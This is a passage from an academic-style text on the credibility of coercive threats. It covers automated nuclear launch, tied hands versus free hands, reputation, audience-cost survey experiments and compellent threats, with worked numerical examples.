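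The survey experiments avoided most of this problem by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. They therefore measured how people respond to an automated threat when there is good reason to believe it exists. A government that only announced such a system should expect a smaller effect.

### Pledges of human control

Horowitz reports that Britain, France and the United States promised in a joint 2022 paper not to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over these weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States also promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no similar pledge, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their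 scenario.

These promises would be very hard to verify, since an inspector would have to examine some of the most secret computer systems in the world. They would also still allow computers to detect an attack and recommend a response, and a president with only minutes to decide may have little other information.

The stronger protection may be that leaders do not want to give up control. Horowitz argues that governments usually avoid tying their own hands over escalation, and that those confident their nuclear forces could survive a first strike have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. Snyder and Diesing likewise found no unambiguous case of a government binding itself irrevocably in a crisis. A state that feared losing its leaders and its weapons in a surprise attack would be more tempted to give up control, as the Soviet Union was when it built Perimeter.

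Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They accept that checking compliance might be impossible, but a formal promise would make the consequences of breaking it more serious. The treaty would also weaken automated threats, because a government that had signed it could not announce a doomsday machine without admitting a violation, and could not use a secret one to coerce anyone.

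### What would show whether automation adds credibility

The existing surveys compare an automated threat with a leader's ordinary threat. A better test would also include other ways of binding a government, such as giving a field commander standing orders to launch. If respondents found that threat as believable as the automated one, the effect on credibility would come from taking the decision away from the leader rather than from using a computer.

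Researchers could also vary the strength of the evidence for the machine, from a bare announcement to confirmed intelligence, and whether the leader can override the machine. If only confirmed and irrevocable systems had an effect, automation would do little for a government that could not prove its claim. Each respondent should estimate the chance of nuclear use both if NATO intervened and if it backed down, because the threat depends on the difference between the two estimates.

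Repeating the study with more officials, particularly those who advise on nuclear crises, would also help, since the public and the members of Parliament responded so differently. If a larger group again became more willing to back down without thinking an attack more likely, that would be strong evidence against the credibility explanation.

Archives could provide evidence beyond surveys. American records might show when officials learned about Perimeter, whether they believed it worked, and whether they then judged Soviet retaliation more certain. But that evidence would still concern retaliation after a nuclear attack. To study automated threats made for gain, researchers would need a crisis in which one side claimed to have switched on such a system, and records of how its opponent's estimates and decisions changed in response.

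## The case for free hands: interests, power and reputation

Tying hands, sinking costs and brinkmanship are all meant to make a threat more believable than the threatener's situation alone would. Some political scientists doubt that governments make or judge threats this way. They think leaders value the freedom to back out, and opponents judge a threat mainly by what is at stake and who is stronger.

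### What free hands are worth

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states prefer to stay flexible even when this makes their threats less effective. If they give up that flexibility, they might have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, one they would have avoided if they had still been free to choose.

Fearon's comparison of tied hands and sunk costs leaves out part of this danger, because a state in that model knows what war would mean for it when it makes the threat. Suppose instead that a state values a province at 90 and expects to win it in a war. There is a four in five chance that its losses would be 50 and a one in five chance that they would be 500, perhaps because a nuclear power would join the other side. The state will learn which only after the target has refused. With free hands, it would fight if the losses were 50 and back down if they were 500, so a refusal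 is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 to it on average. If it had bound itself, it would have to fight in either case, and a refusal would be worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 410 = −50.

If 30% of targets yield to the state when its hands are free, its average payoff is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 32 = 49.4. Tying its hands is better only if that raises the share of targets that yield above 71%.

Reiter therefore expects states to sink costs more readily than they tie their hands, which is the opposite of Fearon's prediction. Clear cases of sunk costs are rare too, however.

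### The Cold War record

Reiter's *Introduction* to the book lists five ways of tying hands and disputes the usual history of each.

| Method | Usual example | Reiter's account |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship | Cuban missile crisis | States did not deliberately create a risk of accidental war |
| Alliances and public commitments | American alliances after 1945 | The treaties let members stay out of a war without breaking them |
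| Tripwire troops | Small American forces in Europe | Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send them to bind themselves |
| Seeming mad | Nixon's bargaining with North Vietnam | Attempts by Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all failed |
| Automatic retaliation | The Soviet Perimeter system | No computer could start a nuclear war |

Reiter argues that crises since 1945 have carried only a trivial risk of accidental war, and that states made provocative moves for other reasons, such as making their forces readier to fight. A defender of brinkmanship could reply that accidents are rare because targets give way first. Reiter therefore examined two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, and found none that succeeded because the target feared accidental war, with the partial exception of Cuba.

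This second finding is the stronger evidence. If 30 crises had each carried a 5% risk of accidental war, the chance of no such war occurring would have been 21%. Fear of a 5% risk of nuclear war could also make a state back down in a minor dispute. But if that fear had often made leaders concede, the records should show more signs of it.

The evidence on alliances shows that governments like to leave themselves a way out. President Johnson and other US presidents used the loose wording of the Manila Pact to stay out of several conflicts. South Vietnam was an exception, because Johnson believed in 1964 that the treaty obliged the United States to defend it. Reiter also finds no clear violation of any alliance treaty since 1945, but this is weak evidence that allies are reliable, because under such wording staying out seldom counts as a violation. Governments that want a firmer commitment sometimes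 publicly state how they read the treaty, which ties their hands to a limited extent.

The evidence on tripwires concerns what American presidents intended when they sent troops abroad. Troops sent for other reasons could still make it hard for the United States to stay out of a war if they were killed in it. Reiter doubts that adversaries often expect the deaths of a small force to have this effect.

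### Judging a threat by power and interests

If leaders seldom bind themselves, something else must make their threats credible. According to the political scientist Daryl Press's "current calculus" theory, a threat is credible if the state making it has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. In this theory, whether the state kept its word in the past matters little.

Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, tested this theory on American and British records of the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Soviet credibility grew even though the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, which should have led opponents who went by its record to believe it less and less. American and British officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, but did not use past Soviet behaviour to predict what Moscow would do.

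*The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) found the same pattern in German decisions in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The effects of power and reputation are harder to separate here than in the Berlin crises, because Britain and France were also making concessions as Germany rearmed. In the Berlin crises, the Soviet record and Soviet power gave opposite predictions about whether Soviet threats would be believed.

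Other sceptics give psychological reasons. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances but its firmness by its character. On this account, a state can gain a reputation among its adversaries for resolve but not for weakness.

The dispute matters for policy because governments sometimes justify going to war by what others would conclude if they stayed out. In 2013, when some American politicians wanted to intervene in Syria, Press and Jennifer Lind argued that there was no hard evidence that the United States would lose credibility by staying out (Dartmouth, *Red Lines and Red Herrings*, 2013).

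### How a small doubt creates a reputation

Game theory gives a reason to expect past conduct does matter. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that a small chance of facing a stubborn opponent can make it worthwhile for ordinary players to act stubbornly too.

Suppose the threatener in the punishment example makes its demand of ten targets in turn, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. Suppose also that it loses 30 instead of 50 by carrying out the threat, so that one later concession, worth 40, more than makes up for the loss. If everyone knew that the threatener was unresolved, it would still get nothing. It would not punish the tenth target, because there would be nobody left to impress, so the tenth would refuse the demand regardless of what had happened before. Punishing the ninth would then achieve nothing either,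 and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the threatener is a stubborn type that always punishes. A lone target would refuse, because 5% is below its critical risk of 20%. But if there are more targets to come, even a threatener that is not stubborn has a reason to punish an early refusal, because backing down would reveal its type and every later target would refuse. The early targets can foresee this, so they comply.

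| Targets left, including this one | Chance of stubbornness needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |

The 4% comes from what the last two targets can infer. If an unresolved threatener punished every refusal by the ninth target, the tenth would learn nothing from the punishment and would still refuse. The threatener therefore punishes only some of the time, at a rate where a punishment raises the tenth target's estimate of stubbornness to 20%. The total chance of punishment is then five times the chance of stubbornness, so a 4% chance of stubbornness gives the ninth target a 20% risk of punishment. The threshold is divided by five again for each earlier target.

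If there is a 5% chance that the threatener is stubborn, the first nine targets comply and only the tenth refuses. A threatener who isn't stubborn collects 360 without punishing anyone. If the first target refused by mistake, the threatener would lose 30 by punishing it but preserve eight later concessions worth 320 in total.

A government's past behavior affects the credibility of its threats only if later targets see its earlier disputes and think those disputes are relevant to their own. A government that would fight for a province might not fight for a distant ally, so its record in one dispute may be a poor guide to how it would act in the other.

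### Does backing down invite challenges?

In such models, a state's past conduct matters because it changes what others believe about the state's interests. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) therefore rejects treating reputation and interests as rival explanations. An opponent may infer from a state's retreat that it cares little about an issue, and later cite that weak interest without mentioning the retreat. The paper adds that leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, so reputation should matter most earlier, when a state is deciding whether to start a crisis.

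Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is one of their examples. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would not respond with force, because it had preferred to make deals over colonial questions since Suez in 1956. Britain's record was discussed before the invasion, so a study of the crisis itself would have missed that discussion. Costa Méndez's inference was also wrong, since Britain fought.

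For a broader test, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and gave each retreat less weight every year until it no longer counted after a decade. They then compared how often other countries started disputes with countries that had recently backed down and with those that had not.

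| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% more likely |

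A country's past behavior still affected its reputation after a change of leader. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes growing agreement among scholars that both states and leaders have reputations.

These are correlations, and a state may yield because it is weak and then attract challengers for the same reason. The effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic capabilities, alliances, distance and the number of recent disputes, and when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time. But a temporary weakness, such as a political crisis, could cause both the retreat and the next challenge. The very large effect for territory may partly reflect unresolved disputes in which a successful challenger makes further demands. The benefit of a past victory appears only after controlling for how many disputes a country had been in,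 so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that yielding does harm.

The data set contains only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so a country's risk of a challenge from any one rival may still be small even if it doubles. Avoiding that increase might not justify a destructive war.

A critic replying in the online magazine War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics fit this narrower position, because a state's record had a weaker effect on onlookers, and retreats over other issues had no clear effect on territorial challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in their own War on the Rocks article, cited evidence from outside interstate crises, including findings that governments that make concessions to separatists face more separatist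 challenges.

This doesn't refute Press's account of how leaders reason once a crisis has begun, but it suggests that his advice never to fight for reputation goes too far, because a retreat may affect whether the next crisis happens.

### Why private words can carry information

A state may also be able to show resolve without a public commitment, a costly signal or a reputation for honesty. In autumn 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

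*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains this by the risk Germany took. If Russia believed Germany, it might have turned hostile and allied with France, Germany's main rival. Germany would hardly have taken that risk unless it cared a great deal about Austria. Fearon's proof that costless claims change nothing assumes that the listener cannot respond by arming or finding new allies.

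Suppose a private threat has a 60% chance of winning a concession worth 40 and a 40% chance of making the target arm and attack. If that war would leave a resolved state 30 worse off and an unresolved one 80 worse off, the threat's expected value is 24 − 12 = 12 for the resolved state and 24 − 32 = −8 for the unresolved one. Only the resolved state makes the threat, so the target can infer resolve from it.

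The separation is less complete in Trager's own numerical example. The target first thinks there is a 14% chance that the threatener would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and the target then gives way 66% of the time. Trager's simulations suggest that such communication makes war less likely, but in this example it makes war slightly more likely. States make threats 46% of the time, and targets respond to 34% of those threats by preparing and attacking, so war follows in about 16% of cases, compared with 14% when states cannot communicate.

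Private threats are informative about a state's resolve only when the risk of a hostile reaction is moderate. If the risk is too small, unresolved states make threats as well. If it is too great, even resolved states keep quiet to catch the target unprepared. Trager suggests that Israel had this reason not to threaten Iraq before bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, since Iraq would probably have strengthened its air defences instead of stopping construction. Some wars may therefore happen because a resolved state hid its intentions from a target that would have given way to a threat.

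### Where these views conflict with tied hands

Reiter disagrees with Schelling and Fearon mainly about what governments do. Reiter accepts that at least some binding devices would work if a state used them properly, and argues that leaders avoid them because they would work. The theory of tied hands can therefore be right about what would happen after a commitment and still be a poor guide to how most crises unfold.

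Press's theory conflicts with the idea that a state can commit itself by staking its reputation abroad. A treaty or public pledge binds a state in this way only if breaking it would make others doubt its later threats. If other states look only at power and interests, this penalty does not exist. Leaders may still act as if it did, as the American and British officials who worried about their reputations perhaps would have. A target that knew leaders believed in the penalty would have reason to take their pledges seriously. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, the penalty is real and should bind leaders most when they expect similar disputes in future. Neither view affects commitments that physically prevent retreat, or penalties that voters impose at home, although historians have doubts about those too.

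Trager contradicts only the claim that words must carry a direct cost to be informative. A private threat that raises the perceived chance of war to 31% may be enough to persuade a target with a critical risk of 20%. A target with a critical risk of 50% would still refuse, and persuading it would require a stronger signal or a binding commitment.

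## Whether leaders pay for backing down

The case for tying hands depends on audience costs being large enough to make leaders fight wars they would otherwise avoid. Survey experiments give good evidence that citizens disapprove of empty threats, but there is much less evidence that their disapproval changes what leaders do.

### Why the historical record hides the penalty

Studying what happened to leaders who backed down can understate the penalty for doing so. Leaders who expect a severe penalty have the most reason not to make empty threats, so the worst cases rarely occur. Suppose 100 leaders are tempted to bluff, and backing down would mean a penalty of 30 for half of them and 2 for the rest. If only the leaders facing the smaller penalty bluff, a historian who studied every retreat would find an average penalty of 2, although the average for all 100 leaders is 16.

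Scholars also disagreed about whether citizens would punish a leader for backing down at all. Tomz (2009) explains in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* that some argued citizens would see bluffing as a sensible strategy, or would care only about how the crisis ended. Others thought citizens might reward a leader for at least trying before giving way.

Tomz had already avoided the selection problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by running an experiment about hypothetical presidents. A representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that one country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president made a threat but did not carry it out. In both versions, the invader took over its neighbour. Details such as the invader's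 strength and motives also varied at random, so that the result would not depend on any one of them.

Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the crisis, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The empty threat therefore added 16 percentage points of disapproval (95% interval, 10 to 22 points). The effect appeared throughout the population and was especially strong among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy.

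### The same test in seven democracies

In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (2025), Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated a later American version of this experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. About 2,000 people in each country took part in the main comparison and rated the leader on a scale from 1 to 7.

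On average, a leader who made an empty threat scored 0.66 points (about a third of a standard deviation) lower than one who stayed out. The effect ranged from −0.29 in India to −0.91 in Germany. In the earlier American study, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found an effect of −1.36. That comparison had only 451 participants, so its estimate is less precise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

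Both studies also included a leader who made the threat and then used force, which allows the audience cost to be split into two effects. The belligerence effect compares this leader with one who stayed out. The inconsistency effect compares a leader who backed down with the one who used force. The two effects add up to the audience cost, apart from rounding.

| Sample | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Audience cost |
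|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| All seven countries | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| United States, earlier study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |

The American audience cost was smaller in 2023 because respondents now preferred a leader who used force to one who stayed out. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that American involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made intervention more popular. Americans had not become more forgiving of broken threats, since the inconsistency effect was slightly larger than before.

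The inconsistency effect matters more for credibility because, once the target has refused, the leader can no longer stay out of the crisis and has to choose between fighting and backing down. Israel has one of the larger audience costs in the table, but an Israeli leader who had made a threat would gain only 0.20 points of approval by carrying it out. A Nigerian leader would gain almost 2 points, even though Nigeria's audience cost is among the smallest. The usual measure of audience costs can therefore be a poor guide to how much pressure a public puts on its leader to carry out a threat.

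### What citizens punish

Doves and hawks both dislike empty threats, but for different reasons. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues measured how hawkish each respondent was on a scale from 1 to 5. Their estimates imply that the most dovish respondents would rate a leader who used force about 0.5 points below one who stayed out, while the most hawkish would rate that leader 0.9 points above one who stayed out. The most dovish would rate a leader who backed down about 0.4 points below one who used force, and the most hawkish about 1.35 points below. A leader with a dovish public would therefore do better not to make the threat, but would have little reason to carry it out once it had failed.

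If citizens value consistency for its own sake, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln promised in his 1861 inaugural address not to invade the Southern states, but within four months he had authorised an attack in Virginia. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, asked 2,226 people to judge American presidents who threatened to enter a war or promised to stay out, and then kept or broke their word. Presidents lost support for breaking their word in either case, but lost more for backing out of a threat than for entering a war they had promised to stay out of.

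In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), the political scientists William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis question whether concern for the country's reputation explains the penalty for backing down. A leader whose threat fails may simply look incompetent. In Tomz's survey, for example, only the president who made the threat had tried to stop the invasion and failed.

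Incompetence probably explains only part of the penalty. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% of the relevant respondents in Tomz's survey said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. The share falls to 61% without those who thought the president had misread the situation. In their own experiment, worries that others would not believe future American promises explained more of the penalty than doubts about the president's competence did. But this evidence relies on people's accounts of their own reasons, which may be incomplete.

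Levy and colleagues also told some respondents that the president had changed course because of new information. This explanation reduced the punishment for entering a war, and respondents rewarded a president who backed out of a threat for this reason. If any leader could use this excuse, a target would have little reason to believe that a public threat was binding. In a real crisis, however, political opponents could dispute the new information, a possibility the survey did not include.

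### Backing down compared with fighting

A leader who has made a threat will not fight to avoid the penalty for backing down if fighting would be even more unpopular. Trager and Lynn Vavreck therefore measured a president's approval after every outcome of the crisis game, including a successful war and an unsuccessful one. They found that the penalty for backing down could be larger than the penalty for fighting and losing. Approval was highest when the other country gave way.

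Presidents lost less approval for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. Trager and Vavreck contrast President George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait "will not stand" with President Kennedy's promise to turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. They expected that Kennedy would have lost more approval by failing to act. Their result supports Fearon's model, in which leaders raise the penalty for retreat before any fighting starts. Tomz had found that the penalty grew once fighting began, but that a show of force beforehand did not increase it.

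The effect of fighting on a president's approval also depended on the president's party. After a lost war, Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones, although the penalty for an empty threat was similar for both. Democratic presidents sometimes did better by fighting a war that achieved nothing than by staying out, particularly when opponents in Congress criticised their policies. Republican presidents had strong reasons to avoid wars they would lose. The same public threat might therefore commit one president more strongly than another.

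Leaders who lose approval do not necessarily lose office. Trager and Vavreck cite work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in power longer after winning a war than after losing one, or after receiving a concession than after staying out of a crisis. Leaders may avoid the wars that would harm them most, which is the selection problem again, so the finding does not prove that voters ignore foreign policy. It is also possible that international crises seldom decide elections.

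To show whether a leader would fight rather than back down, surveys would have to measure the political penalty for both. In the province example from the discussion of tied hands, an unresolved state would lose 10 by fighting, so it fights only if the penalty for backing down exceeds 10. Suppose the leader values staying in office at 100, and backing down would lower the chance of re-election by 15 percentage points. The penalty is 15, and the leader fights. But if fighting would also lower that chance by 8 points, backing down is only 7 worse politically, and the leader backs down. An experiment that compares empty threats only with staying out cannot distinguish these cases.

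### Threats that leave the response open

The United States has long refused to say exactly how it would respond to a chemical or biological attack, which leaves open a nuclear response. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2000 that this policy could become a commitment trap. If the implied threat failed to deter an attack, a president might use nuclear weapons to avoid seeming to back down.

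A later survey experiment tested this idea on 1,001 American adults. In the scenario, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Before the attack, the president had either made no threat, promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options available, or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. The president retaliated with either conventional or nuclear weapons.

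When the president used conventional weapons, approval was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat, but it was significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat. Among respondents who had read the vague threat, approval was lower if the president used nuclear weapons than if the president did not, so public opinion gave the president no reason to use them.

Respondents understood the hint in the vague threat. In a follow-up survey of 151 people, estimates of how likely a nuclear response was did not differ significantly between the two threats. The president in the main experiment always retaliated in some way, so the experiment does not show that a leader could make a vague threat and then do nothing. It suggests that vague threats leave leaders free to choose a milder punishment, and therefore that audience costs add little to the credibility of the nuclear part of the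 threat.

### Whether leaders and opponents expect a penalty

Audience costs might influence leaders who expect voters to punish them for backing down, even if voters would forgive them. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom judged a version of the invasion scenario. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 19 to 66 percentage points, but even the lower end suggests that politicians see a risk in empty threats.

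The penalty for backing down makes a threat more credible only if the target also expects it. Many experiments have found that citizens disapprove when their own leader makes a threat and then backs down. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) examine how people in the target country view that penalty.

One survey, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, asked 1,203 Americans how likely countries in various crises were to stand firm. Both public and private threats made countries seem more resolved. Public threats had a greater effect, as the theory of audience costs predicts, but the difference was small. A leader might gain only a little credibility by making a threat public, while giving up some freedom to back down. But the respondents were ordinary citizens. Officials with intelligence reports and experience of the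 other government might judge a threat differently.

### Autocracies and differences among democracies

Fearon expected democratic leaders to face larger audience costs than autocrats. But when Tomz asked British politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down, only 46% chose the democrat, while 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator cannot share the blame and may depend on looking strong. A dictator who loses power may also be killed, so even a small chance of removal could be a strong reason not to back down.

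The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats answer to powerful insiders, such as party officials or generals. These insiders can make a threat credible if they can act together against the leader, would disapprove of backing down, and are visible to foreign governments. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in showing resolve.

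Ordinary citizens may matter in autocracies too. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved when their government made empty threats. It is harder to know how much this disapproval would affect Chinese leaders, who do not need to win competitive elections.

Citizens in a democracy can punish a leader for backing down only if they find out about it. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that whether they find out depends partly on the number of major parties and on access to the media. Leaders of a country with elections but little reporting on foreign policy may therefore risk less by backing down than leaders of an autocracy with a strong ruling party.

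### Doubts from historical cases

Case studies of crises give the theory less support than surveys do. One set of cases included no example of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Publics did care about their country's honour and reputation for resolve, but largely regardless of whether the leader had made an explicit threat. The authoritarian governments that democracies threatened also did not think about audience costs as the theory assumes.

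The finding about dovish publics fits the survey evidence fairly well, since doves punished leaders much less than hawks did for backing down. The finding about national honour is harder to reconcile with the theory. If voters would punish a leader for giving way even without a public threat, the leader may have a strong reason to fight, but the threat did not create that reason.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Slantchev (2012) objected in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that Trachtenberg had ignored later versions of the theory and that the evidence in many of the cases was unpersuasive. Such cases are difficult to interpret because a leader who fears the public's reaction may never make the threat, and there may be no record of why.

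Leaders can also back down even when they face a penalty for it. In 1863, the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned the German states against intervening in a dispute with Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein. His threat set off a major public debate in Britain, which exposed his government to criticism but also made the threat less credible by showing the German states how divided the country was. The German powers went to war with Denmark anyway, Britain stayed out, and the House of Lords censured Palmerston's government.

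### What would show that the penalty binds leaders

One theme of Hoshiro's *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (2025) is the difference between correlations and mechanisms. A country's leaders might often carry out their public threats because they face large audience costs, or because they only make threats they already intend to carry out. Better evidence would have to separate these explanations.

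Surveys could measure whether the threat itself changes the public's preference for fighting. Suppose respondents give a leader who fights after a threat a rating of 4 and one who backs down a rating of 3, a difference of one point. If they would give a leader who made no threat 4 for fighting and 3.5 for staying out, they already preferred fighting by half a point, and the threat added only the other half. The experiment by Levy and colleagues had groups for all four situations, but its leaders who made no threat had promised to stay out, so fighting meant breaking a commitment.

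Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated audience costs from how states behave in disputes. Their results indicate that larger costs would make the world more peaceful by discouraging potential opponents from starting disputes. They also found that the costs depended on press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries. This method uses the behaviour that the theory is meant to explain, but it depends on having the right model. If a leader refuses to retreat for a reason the model leaves out, such as personal pride, the estimated audience cost could include its effect.

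The most direct evidence would be records of a leader who wanted to back down after a threat failed but fought because of the expected reaction at home. Records from the target's side would also need to show that its officials had noticed the leader's risk at home and taken the threat more seriously because of it.

Leaked threats could provide another test. A leader who chooses to threaten in public may already be more willing to fight than one who threatens in private, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. A leak can make a threat public without the leader's consent. If leaders carried out leaked threats more often than similar threats that stayed secret, this would be good evidence that publicity had made them less willing to back down, provided that nobody had leaked the threats because war was already likely.

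## When compellent threats are made and when they work

A target that believes a threat may still refuse if the demand is too large or if giving in would not make it safe. Both problems are most serious for compellent threats, which demand that the target change its behavior.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

A government that obeys a compellent threat visibly gives way, for example by pulling back troops or handing over land, whereas one that obeys a deterrent threat does nothing and can say that it never planned to attack. The political scientist Robert Art argued that the humiliation of visibly giving way makes targets of compellent threats more determined to resist.

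People also tend to dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining the same amount. In the punishment example, the target has 100 and must give up 40, and its critical risk is 20%. If losses count double, giving up 40 feels like losing 80, and punishment, which would take the target from 100 to −100, feels like losing 400. The critical risk is still 20% because both losses have doubled. But if the target has 60 and hopes to take another 40, the gain counts as only 40, while punishment, which would take it from 60 to −100, feels like losing 320. Its critical risk is then 40 / (40 + 320), or 11%, so a deterrent threat needs to be only about half as believable as a compellent one.

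Giving in to a compellent threat may also invite further demands. In the earlier version of this example, that possibility doubled the critical risk. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that obeying a deterrent threat does not carry this danger.

Compellent threats seem to have succeeded less often than deterrent threats. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, found that targets fully complied with 41% of compellent threats, while two earlier studies of threats to defend other countries found success rates of 59% and 50%. But a deterrent threat appears to succeed whenever the target doesn't act, even if the target never intended to. Lebow and Stein (1990) argued that this makes deterrence successes hard to identify, so the true gap could be smaller.

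### How much to demand

Before attacking Finland in 1939, Stalin wanted as much of its territory as he could get but preferred not to fight for it. His negotiators pointed to an island on a map and repeatedly asked whether Finland would give it up. The Finns realised that the negotiators were testing how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate. Stalin moved little from his original demands. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although it won him more land than he had asked for.

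Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, uses this crisis to introduce a version of the earlier take-it-or-leave-it game, in which the coercer does not know whether its target is tough, with a low cost of war, or weak, with a high one. Only two demands make sense, the most that a tough target would accept and the most that a weak one would accept. The coercer makes the larger demand if the chance that the target is tough is below

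(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost).

If the target is weak, the larger demand gains the coercer an extra amount equal to the difference between a weak target's war costs and a tough target's. If the target is tough, the larger demand leads to war, and the coercer ends up worse off than with the smaller demand by the two sides' combined war costs.

Military power changes this calculation because it reduces what the coercer would lose in a war and increases what the target would lose. The table compares two coercers that each want a good worth 1 and face a 30% chance that the target is tough.

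| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 40% | 60% |
| Coercer's cost of war | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tough target's cost of war | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weak target's cost of war | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Smaller demand | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Larger demand | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Makes the larger demand if the chance of a tough target is below | 20% | 37.5% |
| Chance that the threat fails | 0% | 30% |
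| Coercer's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A stronger coercer gets more on average but fails more often, because it has less to lose by risking the larger demand. If added strength improved only its chance of winning, and war did each side as much harm as before, the larger and smaller demands would rise by the same amount, so the coercer would demand more but fail no more often.

The model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets that seem determined. If the chance that the target was tough rose from 30% to 40%, the stronger coercer would demand only 0.75 and always get it. Giving in is therefore not good evidence of weakness, because the coercer may have made a modest demand when the target seemed determined.

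Real coercers can haggle instead of making a single demand, but this may matter less than it seems. Fey and Kenkel (2019) proved that for any equilibrium outcome of a crisis negotiation, some take-it-or-leave-it offer would produce the same risk of war and division of benefits.

A possible second dispute makes weak targets harder to coerce. Suppose the stronger coercer may make another demand later, and that possible dispute counts half as much as the present one. A weak target that gives in now reveals its weakness and will face a demand of 0.90 next time. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 0.75. The weak target will therefore accept a demand of at most 0.825 in the first dispute, compared with 0.90 if there were no second. Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that a challenger could allow for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but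 that military strength makes the information problem worse.

### The record from 1918 to 2001

Sechser's data set contains 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it did not. The demand had to be explicit and require a material change. Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea does not count, because American forces had not yet crossed the border. The data set also leaves out threats made during wars, threats against rebels and terrorist groups, and cases in which a state seized something and then told the owner to accept the loss. It includes probable bluffs, because the target could not have been sure at the time.

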